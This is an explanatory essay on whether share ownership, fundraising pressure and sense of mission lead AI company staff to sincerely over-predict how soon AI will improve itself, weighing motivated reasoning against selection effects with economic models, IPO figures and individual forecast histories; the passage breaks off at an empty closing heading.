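# Motivated reasoning at AI companies: how equity, fundraising and mission could inflate sincere forecasts of AI self-improvement

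## What motivated reasoning is, and what people at AI companies stand to gain

Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting to reach a conclusion affects how a person seeks, weighs or remembers evidence, without the person noticing. Psychologists have argued about it for decades. It has recently become a practical concern in artificial intelligence, because many of the people best placed to forecast AI progress own part of the companies building AI.

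Suppose a journalist asks a researcher who owns shares in the AI company she works for when AI systems will be able to do research like hers. She honestly answers "around 2028". She knows these systems better than almost anyone who might check her answer, but she will also be much richer if investors come to agree with her. She may be no better able than her audience to tell how much of her answer comes from her knowledge and how much from her shares.

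Most later work on the subject starts from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of a large body of psychological experiments. Kunda defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it turns out to be, from directional goals, where a person wants to reach a particular conclusion. On Kunda's account, both kinds of goal affect which beliefs and rules of inference a person applies to a problem. Someone with an accuracy goal picks the methods that seem most appropriate, while someone with a directional goal picks the ones that seem most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

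Kunda gives the example of people who want to believe that they will do well academically. Such a student recalls more of her successes than her failures, and she may also come up with a theory of why someone with her character tends to do well at university. Because the memories are real and the theory may be sensible, she feels entitled to her conclusion and does not notice that she could also use what she knows to support the opposite one. Kunda calls this the "illusion of objectivity", a term she borrowed from the psychologists Pyszczynski and Greenberg. An AI researcher could reason in the same way. She might recall the afternoon when a model ran a difficult experiment by itself more readily than the week she spent finding out why its results were wrong.

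Kunda wrote that people come to "believe what they want to believe only to the extent that reason permits". They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they give up the conclusion if they cannot. For example, an employee of an AI company cannot convince herself that AI already does all of the company's research, because she can see her colleagues doing some of it. This limit matters for forecasting because how far motivation can shift a belief depends on how much the evidence leaves open.

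A strong wish to be right might restrain the wish for a particular answer, and Kunda's evidence on accuracy goals gives this some support. When experimenters led people to expect that they would have to justify their judgements, they relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, however, this warning had no effect if it came after people had seen the information. Wanting to be accurate also helps only people who have a better method available and recognise it as better. In one experiment, people who expected to justify themselves were more easily swayed by irrelevant details. The subjects in most of this work also had no reason to prefer one answer to another, unlike a researcher with shares, who presumably wants to be right as well.

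### What the forecasts are about

The forecasts concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build the next ones. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set out its view in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a statement by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. As Fortune (2026) reported, they wrote that Claude now produces more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. They expected this to lead towards systems that design, build and train their own successors. A timeline in the statement runs from people writing code on laptops in 2021 to today's autonomous agents, and then to a stage labelled "Closing the loop" and dated "20XX?".

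The company said that AI had not reached this point and that the outcome was not inevitable, according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a commentary on the statement. The company also said that the length of task AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, and that research taste (the sense of which questions are worth pursuing) and alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) remained the hardest parts for AI. A month earlier, Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, had given a more definite forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), putting the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

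People can make a reasonable-looking case in either direction from statements like these. The code figures at best measure uplift, which is how much more a worker produces with AI tools than without them. Acceleration, which is how much faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period, could be far smaller, because the extra code may matter less than the code engineers used to write by hand, and research may be limited more by computing power or good ideas than by code. There is no agreed way to convert uplift into acceleration. Similarly, one reader will take the 80% figure to mean that a machine has taken over most of the work, and another that it has taken over the easy part. Either could make a decent argument to a neutral listener.

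Forecasts of AI self-improvement also take a long time to check. A weather forecaster learns the result the next day, but Clark's forecast runs to the end of 2028. Because it is a probability, a miss would not show that he had been wrong to make it; judging that would require a series of his forecasts. The term "recursive self-improvement" is also used loosely. Axios explained it as AI contributing to the speed of AI research, something Anthropic already reports signs of. Fortune explained it as AI systems building their successors autonomously, which has not happened. Someone could easily collect evidence for the weaker claim and feel more confident of the stronger one.

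### Four ways to arrive at the same date

Suppose the researcher's "around 2028" is too early. That does not yet make it a case of motivated reasoning.

She may have lied. If she privately expects 2035 but says 2028 because her company is about to raise money, that is strategic exaggeration, which means making a stronger claim than one believes in order to gain by it. Her private forecast may still be well reasoned.

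Unlike a liar, a forecaster with a motivated belief means what she says. But if she had owned no equity, she would have focused on other evidence, or questioned the same evidence harder, and forecast a later date.

Perhaps neither the shares nor the job changed her mind. She may have expected 2028 when she was still a student and taken the job for that reason, while classmates who expected 2060 went to work on something else. The average forecast inside the company would then be earlier than the average outside it. This is a selection effect, a difference between groups caused by who joins or stays rather than by members changing their beliefs, and it doesn't show which group is right.

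Or she may have made an ordinary mistake, such as extending a trend in task length that was about to flatten. An academic with no shares would have extended it too, given the same chart.

Her answer is a sincere forecast in every case except the lie, meaning that she believes it, whether or not it is biased. A real forecast can mix these causes, and it is hard to tell them apart from outside. Psychologists faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, when, as Kunda recounts, critics reviewed the experiments that seemed to show people believing what suited them. The critics found that they could explain the results without appealing to what the subjects wanted, because the flattering conclusion looked more plausible given what the subjects already believed. Some theorists decided that experiments of that type could never settle the matter. Kunda responded by looking at the steps of the reasoning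 as well as its conclusion.

The same approach suggests three kinds of evidence to look for here. Private messages, or bets people make with their own money, can expose a lie. Comparing what someone expected before she had shares with what she expected afterwards helps show whether she changed her mind or already held that view when she joined. The forecasts of outsiders who see the same data but have no stake in the outcome give some idea of how many people would have made the same mistake without an incentive.

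A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's gain depends on a judgement that others rely on to be impartial. It can exist without biasing the person's reasoning. If a government relies on the researcher's forecast when it drafts a law, she has a conflict of interest even if the shares have never affected her thinking. Anthropic uses the same idea in its corporate governance. A majority of its board answers to a trust, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested".

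### What the shares are worth

AI companies, like most technology start-ups, pay their staff partly in equity, often as options. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, so its holder gains only what the share is worth above that price. Other employees receive stock units, which turn into shares on a set date without any purchase. Both kinds of equity usually vest, meaning that employees earn them in instalments, commonly over four years with nothing in the first year. Someone who leaves early forfeits the rest.

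A change in the share price affects option holders more, in percentage terms, than ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's stock closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading and at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of about 10%. A hypothetical employee with options to buy shares at $20 would have seen her gain shrink by about 12%. A colleague who joined later and had options at $60 would have lost about 26% of hers.

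Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The evening before, it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its advertised range of $70 to $78, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any listing on record. Shares opened at $111.50 and peaked that day at $114.99, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By the close on 23 November, the price was less than 6% above what the first buyers had paid.

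News reports give different values for the company at the end of its first day of trading. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts it at about $1.76 trillion, while *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. The reports probably counted shares differently. The higher figure fits a fully diluted count, which includes shares that employees and others have a right to but do not yet hold. Nolan added on 28 November that the value had since fallen closer to $1 trillion, but that figure may also use a narrower count, so the share price is a more reliable measure of how far the stock fell.

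Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts the staff at 5,300 and expects many of them to become millionaires as they sell their shares. On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, wrote of millionaires "if not billionaires". Employees cannot sell all their shares yet, because most holders face a lockup (a ban on sales after a listing) of up to 180 days, and the seven co-founders face one of up to 365 days. Canelakes notes that both lockups could end sooner, depending on when the company publishes certain results. Both will end before the end of 2028, the deadline in Clark's forecast.

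It is unclear how much of Anthropic's listing price depends on self-improvement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the prospectus that "closing the loop" is the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at it. This is one reader's interpretation of a long legal document. Buyers were clearly paying for growth, though. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the listing price valued Anthropic, fully diluted, at about 22 times a year's revenue at that rate. The company also has reason to care what investors expect. Before the listing it had $131 billion on hand and commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, and Mowshowitz thinks it will need more.

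OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, is still private. It plans to list in 2027, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply. Equity in a private company has no daily market price, and staff can generally sell only when the company allows it. Private companies also do not have to publish the detail required in a prospectus, so the figures here are mostly Anthropic's.

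### Shares promised to charity

A large part of this wealth may go to charity rather than to the people who now hold it. About half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares through a donation-matching programme. According to Canelakes, the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each one pledged by newer employees. An early employee who pledges 1,000 shares therefore sends 4,000 to charity, and each $1 rise in the share price adds $4,000 to the gift.

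The technology news site TechCrunch, whose estimates Canelakes cites, valued the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's match at about $53 billion, with the stock at $95. If the pledges all come from current staff, they average nearly $9 million per participant, though a few early employees must raise that average considerably. Separately, the company has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the fully diluted total, into its own charitable fund, and the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The pledges, match and fund were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and about $144 billion at $87.64. A pledge changes who gets the money, but people disagree about whether it also removes the bias.

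The co-founders have made a looser promise, to give away 80% of their equity. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the seven founders' combined stock at about $99 billion, based on the last price private investors had paid. Pollard reported that the pledged part alone was worth $112 billion at the listing price a month later. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. They are not legally binding, and the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. If they keep the promise in full, they will still have shares worth about $28 billion at the listing price, or $4 billion each on average.

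## The view that incentives inflate sincere forecasts

Some critics of the AI industry think its incentives lead forecasters to expect self-improvement too soon. This inflation view differs from the charge that the forecasts are just marketing, because it holds that the forecasters believe what they say. The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting came close to making the marketing charge when he told AFP that companies' big investments "have to pay off" (Barfield, 2025, *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*).

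The blogger SE Gyges argued for the inflation view in 2025, in a dispute over *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, published that scenario with several co-authors in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research at a fictional American company within about two years. Gyges thought Kokotajlo and his co-authors probably meant well, but kept settling uncertain questions with the answer OpenAI would have liked. For example, they treated computing power as the main factor in who wins, and took benchmark scores (results on standard tests) as a guide to how useful a model would be in research. Gyges's explanation was that people can spend so long surrounded by a story that appeals to investors that they can no longer see past it, and will repeat it without being paid to.

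In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a commenter, S.K., objected that Kokotajlo had left OpenAI over safety and that the authors said they hoped their scenario would not come true. Gyges replied that leaving showed Kokotajlo disagreed with the company "in at least one serious way", but not that he had stopped relying on its assumptions. S.K. also checked two of the scenario's early predictions. The authors had expected AI agents to score 65% on a test of basic computer use and 85% on a coding test by mid-2025, and the best results S.K. cited were about 60% and 75%. Both predictions were a little high, which fits the inflation view, but two small misses could easily be ordinary error.

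Gyges also flatly rejected the scenario's assumption that AI assistants would make a leading company's research 50% faster during the period it covered, and this objection has held up less well. In November 2026 METR, which tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they would previously have done in two. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to help from AI. The two figures measure different things and the scenario's date was earlier, but the assumption no longer looks far-fetched. Gyges may have been wrong to dismiss it, even if the explanation of why the scenario's writers found it attractive was correct.

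Two days before Anthropic's listing, Salvaggio, a more recent sceptic, presented METR's estimate alongside the planned share sale and referred to advocates who "want to believe" that self-improvement is near. Most of his argument is technical, though, and he doesn't explain how the money would influence anyone's beliefs.

### From a preference to a forecast

If AI research is automated by 2028, a researcher's shares in her AI company will probably be worth far more than if it takes until 2050. She gains nothing from believing in the early date, because her private opinion doesn't affect the share price. But she has a reason to want the early date to be true, and motivated reasoning requires that kind of desire.

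Her company also needs money, and investors will pay more for a company that seems close to automating research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a possible example in their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which the blogger jsr6720 quotes in *AI Hype machine*. Ilya Sutskever had reason to promote scaling (building larger models with more data) while he was at OpenAI and it was raising money. He later founded a company with much less capital, which they wrote was "perhaps" why he began to talk about training data running out. He could have changed his mind because the evidence changed, or changed only what he said in public. Fundraising might also affect belief more directly, if people come to believe a claim by having to convince others of it.

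A researcher's wish for her work to matter could also inflate her forecast. If AI will soon build its own successors, she is taking part in one of the most important events in history, whereas if that is decades away, she is improving a useful product. In his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith cites a report that OpenAI ranks self-improvement above making models that sell. Someone who has organised her career around that goal would find it painful to conclude that it is far off. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, similarly argued that people whose reputation, funding and stock options depend on AI development find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He was explaining why developers might play down danger, which they can do while still expecting fast progress.

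A preference has little effect on a forecast when the evidence is clear, but the evidence on AI self-improvement is open to interpretation. Naam, a sceptic, calculates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that the field needs better data, and Smith, who remains undecided, notes that the calculation rests on many assumptions. Salvaggio describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers that were not yet public, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up the software for an experiment, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the agents lack something essential to research, while a believer could just as reasonably expect the next models to do better, since earlier models improved at many things they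 had been bad at.

Outsiders also cannot see some of the best evidence. METR said Anthropic had removed the most useful material from its published report because it might help competitors. Insiders may therefore have good reasons for confidence that they cannot share, and outsiders cannot check whether insiders are giving those reasons too much weight.

Small biases can combine into a large error in a researcher's forecast, even if she could defend each step. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gives a 30% chance that AI research is automated by 2028, or odds of 3 to 7. She reads a hopeful paper carefully and skims a gloomy one. She asks a colleague about a model's best result but forgets to ask how often the model failed. If five such biases each raise her odds by 20%, together they multiply the odds by about 2.5, and she ends up at 52%.

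Colleagues would catch some of this if they leaned in different directions, but they own the same shares and work on the same project. Gyges mostly blamed the information that circulates inside a company, and gave little weight to any shares Kokotajlo might still have. Promising projects get time and staff, and good news spreads more widely than bad. An employee who weighed everything she heard fairly would still be too optimistic, because someone had already filtered what reached her. Incentives would still be the source of her optimism, but it would not strictly be motivated reasoning on her part, and selling her shares would not correct it.

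### Mayraz's model of wishful thinking

The economist Guy Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, put the effect of wanting something to be true into a single formula:

π(s) ∝ p(s) × e^(ψ × f(s))

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as "AI research is automated by 2028", and p(s) is the probability a person would give s if she had nothing at stake. f(s) is her payoff if s is true. Mayraz measures payoffs in utility, so they can include anything she cares about, including money. π(s) is the probability she actually gives s. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so after multiplying, we rescale the results to add up to 1.

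The strength of the bias is ψ (the Greek letter psi), which Mayraz calls the coefficient of relative optimism. It is zero for a realist, positive for a wishful thinker and negative for a pessimist, who finds an outcome less likely the more she wants it. p(s) may differ from the true probability, since people with nothing at stake also make mistakes.

Suppose the researcher would put the chance of automation by 2028 at 30% if she had no stake in it, and that her payoff is 1 unit higher if it happens. With ψ = 1, the formula multiplies 0.30 by e (about 2.72), which gives 0.815, and leaves the 0.70 for the other outcome unchanged. Dividing 0.815 by the total of 1.515 gives a belief of about 54%. With ψ = 0.3, the multiplier is only 1.35 and her belief is 37%. Someone planning around her forecast might act much the same at 37% as at 30%, but at 54% the researcher thinks automation is more likely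 than not.

The same bias has much less effect on someone who is already nearly certain:

| Belief with nothing at stake | Belief with ψ = 0.3 | Belief with ψ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 37% | 54% |
| 95% | 96% | 98% |

These values of ψ are only illustrations. The size of the bias depends on ψ multiplied by the difference in payoff, and the unit of payoff is arbitrary, so nobody can calculate a researcher's bias from her shareholding alone.

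Mayraz points out that his formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The wishful thinker treats her interests as if they were evidence. With ψ = 1, owning the shares affects the researcher's forecast as much as an experimental result that was 2.72 times as likely if automation was coming by 2028 as if it was not. In Mayraz's account, she is unaware of the bias and acts on the judgement it produces.

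Forecasts are often dates, and a later version of the model, in *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2013), is more convenient for these. Mayraz considers a person whose unbiased forecast follows a bell curve and whose payoff changes by a constant amount, a, per unit. Her bias shifts the whole curve by ψ × a × σ², where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of her uncertainty. Suppose ψ × a is 0.25 for each year that automation comes sooner. If her standard deviation is two years, her central date becomes one year earlier. If it is four years, the date becomes four years earlier, so doubling the uncertainty quadruples the bias. The curve keeps its width, so a forecaster who honestly reports a wide range of dates could still have put the whole range too early.

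This formalizes the point about loose evidence. Another economics paper called *Wishful Thinking* gives asset bubbles as a typical setting for the bias, because several theories compete and very little evidence separates them. Forecasts of self-improvement seem to fit that description rather well.

The model also implies that a person's belief can change when her stake changes, even if she learns nothing new, so a grant of shares could bring the researcher's expected date forward. An optimist who already holds an asset tends to underestimate its risk and buy more, which gives her a bigger stake and a stronger bias. The researcher might keep shares that a financial adviser would tell her to sell. Outsiders could correctly take this as proof that she believes her forecast, but it would not show that the forecast was unbiased.

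### When being wrong is expensive

*Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people who enjoy looking forward to good things. Optimism makes them happier now, but it also leads them to worse decisions, which make them less happy later. Their beliefs settle where average happiness over their whole lives is highest, so they are more careful when a mistake would hurt them a lot.

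In this model, a little optimism nearly always makes a person better off. Someone with accurate beliefs already makes the best available decisions, so becoming slightly more hopeful harms them very little, and the small pleasure she gains outweighs that harm. As her optimism grows, the harm from her mistakes rises faster than the pleasure, until more hope no longer makes her better off. Brunnermeier and Parker describe this weighing as unconscious, so their optimists are as sincere as Mayraz's.

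The two models make different predictions about what happens when accuracy matters more. Mayraz worked out both for forecasters who earn a bonus for being right. In the version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model that he used, a bonus five times as large cuts the bias to a fifth. In his own model the bonus makes no difference, and in an experiment he ran with students, a larger bonus did not shrink the bias. High stakes reduce bias in his model only if they lead people to get better information and so become less uncertain. A company can reduce its uncertainty about how much its engineers gain from AI tools by paying for a careful study, but it can't pay to learn the results of research that nobody has done yet.

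Brunnermeier and Parker's model suggests that people at an AI company will be most optimistic when a mistake would do them little harm. A researcher who gives a journalist too early a date loses little. An executive who orders tens of billions of dollars of computing power based on the same date could ruin the company, and so would be expected to be more careful. If Mayraz is right, the two could be equally biased, provided they have as much to gain and are as uncertain. One could test this by comparing the dates behind a company's budgets with the dates its staff give in interviews, although a gap might also mean that staff exaggerate in interviews.

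Even if Brunnermeier and Parker are right, their model is less reassuring for people outside the company. In it, only the harm a person expects to suffer herself restrains her optimism. If a government writes a bad law because it trusted the researcher's forecast, most of the harm falls on other people.

### What the inflation view has to establish

Both models assume that the forecaster wants the early date, but many people at AI companies also fear what fast self-improvement could do. If their fear outweighs their hope, wishful thinking makes their forecasts too late rather than too early under Mayraz's formula. Supporting the inflation view therefore requires evidence of what these people want on balance, which their shareholdings alone don't show.

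The view also needs evidence that forecasters' beliefs changed once they had something to gain. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested to AFP that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join AI companies, which would be a selection effect rather than a change in belief.

This view also requires that the companies' forecasts be too early, and later forecasts from academics don't prove that they are. Barfield cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AI that matches human intelligence. Around the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that such AI could arrive as early as 2026. The survey question covered only one method and gave no date, so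 its results are hard to compare with Amodei's forecast. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, so the sceptics may have been wrong instead.

Finally, the bias has to be big enough to matter. If incentives moved a forecast from 30% to 37%, the effect would be real, but it would probably be too small to distinguish from the disagreement that well-informed people have about AI for other reasons.

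## The view that believers join, and the companies do not change their minds

Well-informed people disagree about when AI will be able to improve itself, and that disagreement could be enough to explain why AI companies expect it so soon. On this view, the early forecasts are a selection effect, because employees already held them when they joined and owning shares did not change them.

Pay can help sort people in this way. Imagine a young AI company that pays $100,000 a year less than an established firm and instead offers shares that will be worth $3 million after four years if AI can do AI research by then, and nothing if it can't. A candidate who puts the chance at 10% values the shares at $300,000, which is less than the $400,000 in salary she would give up, so she declines. Another who puts it at 40% values them at $1.2 million and accepts. The people with the most shares would then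 expect the earliest dates because those expectations led them to take the shares, but an outsider might conclude that the shares had swayed them.

In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the research group AI Impacts applied similar reasoning to the whole field. A person's view of AI depends partly on what she knows and partly on other things, such as how optimistic she is in general. If optimists are more likely to go into AI, experts will predict earlier dates than randomly chosen people would if they became equally well informed.

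AI Impacts tested for this selection effect in a dataset of predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Some of the forecasters worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Their median forecast put human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median forecast of other AI researchers. The data are old, though, and the statements made since 2000 include only 13 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. AI Impacts acknowledged that the AGI researchers might know more, and treated two decades as roughly the most that selection could account for.

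### How far selection can move an average

Suppose people who could work at AI companies were asked when AI will automate AI research, and their answers followed a bell curve centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of 5 years. Suppose also that the 10% who gave the earliest dates, all before about mid-2033, then join the companies.

Dividing the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off (0.1755) by the share of people below it (0.10) gives the joiners' average forecast, which is 1.755 standard deviations, or 8.8 years, earlier than the overall average. The joiners therefore expect automation in about 2031 on average, and everyone else expects it in about 2041. A survey would show a gap of nearly ten years between insiders and outsiders, even though nobody had reasoned badly or changed their mind.

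A company's first employees might be a more extreme group. If only the 1% with the earliest forecasts join, their average forecast is about 2027, 13.3 years earlier than the overall average. But most people also choose jobs for reasons unrelated to AI forecasts, such as salary or location, which weakens the effect. If the correlation between the tendency to join and expecting an early date is only 0.5, the 8.8-year gap shrinks to 4.4 years.

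Whether the joiners are wrong depends on why people disagreed. If they had different evidence and each interpreted their own correctly, someone who forecasts 2031 has good grounds for it, and a company full of such people is not biased. But if everyone had the same evidence, and a fair reading of it gives 2040, their disagreement is all error and the joiners' forecasts are 8.8 years too early.

Error probably accounts for some, but not all, of the variance in forecasts (the square of the standard deviation). If it accounts for half, the joiners' forecast is too early by half of 8.8 years, and correcting for this moves it from 2031 to about 2036. This assumes that the group as a whole is right to expect automation in 2040. If most people expect it too late, selection could bring the companies closer to the truth.

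### Choosing what one overrates

Even a perfectly rational person will tend to expect too much of the job she chooses, according to a model in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* by the economist Eric Van den Steen (2004). In the model, people start with different beliefs and choose whichever action they think most likely to succeed. Each person overestimates some options and underestimates others, and she is more likely to choose one she overestimates.

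For example, suppose a graduate has offers from an AI company, a drug company and a robotics firm, each of which really has a 30% chance of achieving its main goal. Her estimates of those chances are unbiased but rough, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. On average, her highest estimate will be about 38%. With ten offers, it would be about 45%. If she joins the company that looks most likely to succeed, she will probably be too hopeful about it before she owns any shares.

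Steiner and Stewart, in *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, compare this effect to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who wins an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The graduate's error comes from her rough estimates, so it would disappear if she could judge each company's chances exactly. Forecasts of self-improvement are rough, so the same error could be large in them.

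Van den Steen also showed that people in his model credit their successes to their own choices, blame their failures on outside causes, and overestimate how precise their estimates are. A researcher with these biases might credit a good AI model to her company's approach and blame a poor one on a shortage of chips, so disappointing results would do little to change her forecast.

*Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, points out that if choice itself causes the overoptimism, people should overestimate an option even before they choose it. Motivated reasoning would predict different timing. In four studies, students and managers were too optimistic about the options they chose, and behaved as if they did not realise that they were more likely to choose options they had overestimated. Nobody has run such a study on people deciding whether to join an AI company, and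 if a candidate already badly wants the job, that wish could bias her judgment before she accepts.

### Hiring for the mission

Companies can add to this sorting through hiring. Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, modelled how a firm's staff come to agree, often without anyone intending it. Managers screen candidates, candidates look for firms that suit them, and employees learn together from work that the manager directs. In the model, agreement is stronger among more important employees and under managers with strong beliefs, and it survives staff turnover. Learning together does change people's minds, so the agreement comes only partly from selection, but it doesn't require anyone to want a particular conclusion.

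Anthropic screens openly for commitment to its mission. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that all candidates have a "culture interview" with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. Someone on the anonymous workplace site Blind wrote that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Two former employees told Axios that the question is a recent addition, though posts on Blind suggest that candidates were already being asked it in 2025.

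If the interview question works, it favours people who care less about the share price, so owning shares should distort their forecasts less. But the question also assumes that AI could become dangerous enough for a company to abandon it. Someone who thinks such AI is 40 years away may find it harder to give a convincing answer, and may never have applied. The interview could therefore reduce motivated reasoning about money while selecting more strongly for people who forecast early dates.

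Candidates can also rehearse, and Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Anthropic advertises base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, so the jobs are now attractive even to people with no strong views about AI. Axios reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

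If selection explains the companies' early dates, these newer employees should give later dates than the people who joined when the pay was worse. But the same difference would appear if owning shares inflates forecasts, because the earliest employees generally have the most valuable shares. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same people over time.

### Forecasts before, during and after

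A useful record would contain a person's forecasts from before she joined, after she received shares and after she gave them up. Any change in her forecasts could also have a third explanation, that she learned something at the company that outsiders don't know.

| Explanation | Before joining | After receiving shares | After giving up the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already earlier than outsiders' forecasts | Changes as outsiders' forecasts do | Changes as outsiders' forecasts do |
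| Motivated reasoning | Similar to outsiders' forecasts | Becomes earlier than outsiders' forecasts | Moves back towards outsiders' forecasts |
| Inside knowledge | Similar to outsiders' forecasts | Becomes earlier than outsiders' forecasts | Stays earlier until outsiders learn the same things |

The comparison with outsiders matters because everyone's forecasts change as news comes in. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* (2026) shows that forecasters generally moved to later dates in 2025 and back towards earlier ones in 2026. If an employee's date moves four years earlier while similar outsiders move three years, only the extra year needs explaining. People who leave a company also usually keep their vested shares, so they still have a financial stake in it.

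Even this comparison could mislead, because people who choose to join may respond to news differently from those who don't. Klein (2007), in *Formation of Beliefs About Markets*, describes the same difficulty in politics, where it is hard to tell whether living in Berkeley turns people to the left or people on the left move to Berkeley. Klein points to a study by Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky that compared the beliefs of nearly identical groups of squatters who differed in whether they had legal title to their land.

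A funding round that sharply raises an AI company's share price could provide a similar test. People who join a month before the round get options at the old price, and people who join a month after it get them at the new price. The two groups probably had similar views when they applied. If the earlier group came to expect faster progress than the later group, their larger gains would be a likely reason.

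### People who moved in or out

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* scenario Gyges criticised, has an unusually full record of forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his medians for AGI, the dates by which he thought it had an even chance of arriving. His median was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2029 in 2021. He joined OpenAI in 2022, and by December of that year his median was 2027. Of the 43 years his forecast moved, 41 came before he joined. His forecasting may have helped him get the job. *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that OpenAI hired him about a year after he published a scenario for the years to 2026, much of which proved roughly right.

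The last two years of that change could have come from motivated reasoning, inside knowledge or public news. Eli Lifland, one of his co-authors, did not work at OpenAI, and his median forecast moved much further over a similar period, from 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. In January 2025 his median was still 2027, but a year later it was December 2030. Lifland also pushed his median four years later between April 2025 and January 2026, so Kokotajlo's change may not have been a bias wearing off. Both men then moved their forecasts earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

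Kokotajlo's record fits selection better than motivated reasoning, but it has weaknesses as evidence. His early medians are rough conversions from other forecasts, and a 2023 entry is about automating remote jobs. He might also have stuck to an early date to stay consistent after his incentives changed. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he and his colleagues acknowledged that they might have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views.

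Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He told Axios that he left before his Anthropic shares vested but still had equity in OpenAI (*Scoop*, 2026). He also said that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). His account is evidence that their fears are sincere, but it doesn't show whether they had the same fears before they joined.

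Coxon is also an unusual case, because someone who resigns in alarm probably takes fast progress very seriously. An employee who decided that progress would be slow might take another job without any press coverage. If enough people did that, the average forecast inside the company would become earlier even if nobody who stayed changed their mind.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had published many of his views on AI risk before he joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. Outsiders can compare those views with what he writes later. But his earlier views are mostly about how dangerous AI is, so the comparison is a weaker test of whether he comes to expect advanced AI sooner.

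Three outspoken people cannot tell us much about thousands of employees. Suppose individual forecasts typically shift by about three years for reasons unrelated to shares, and owning shares makes them one year earlier on average. Researchers would need to follow about 140 people who joined and 140 similar people who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

### What a listener should do

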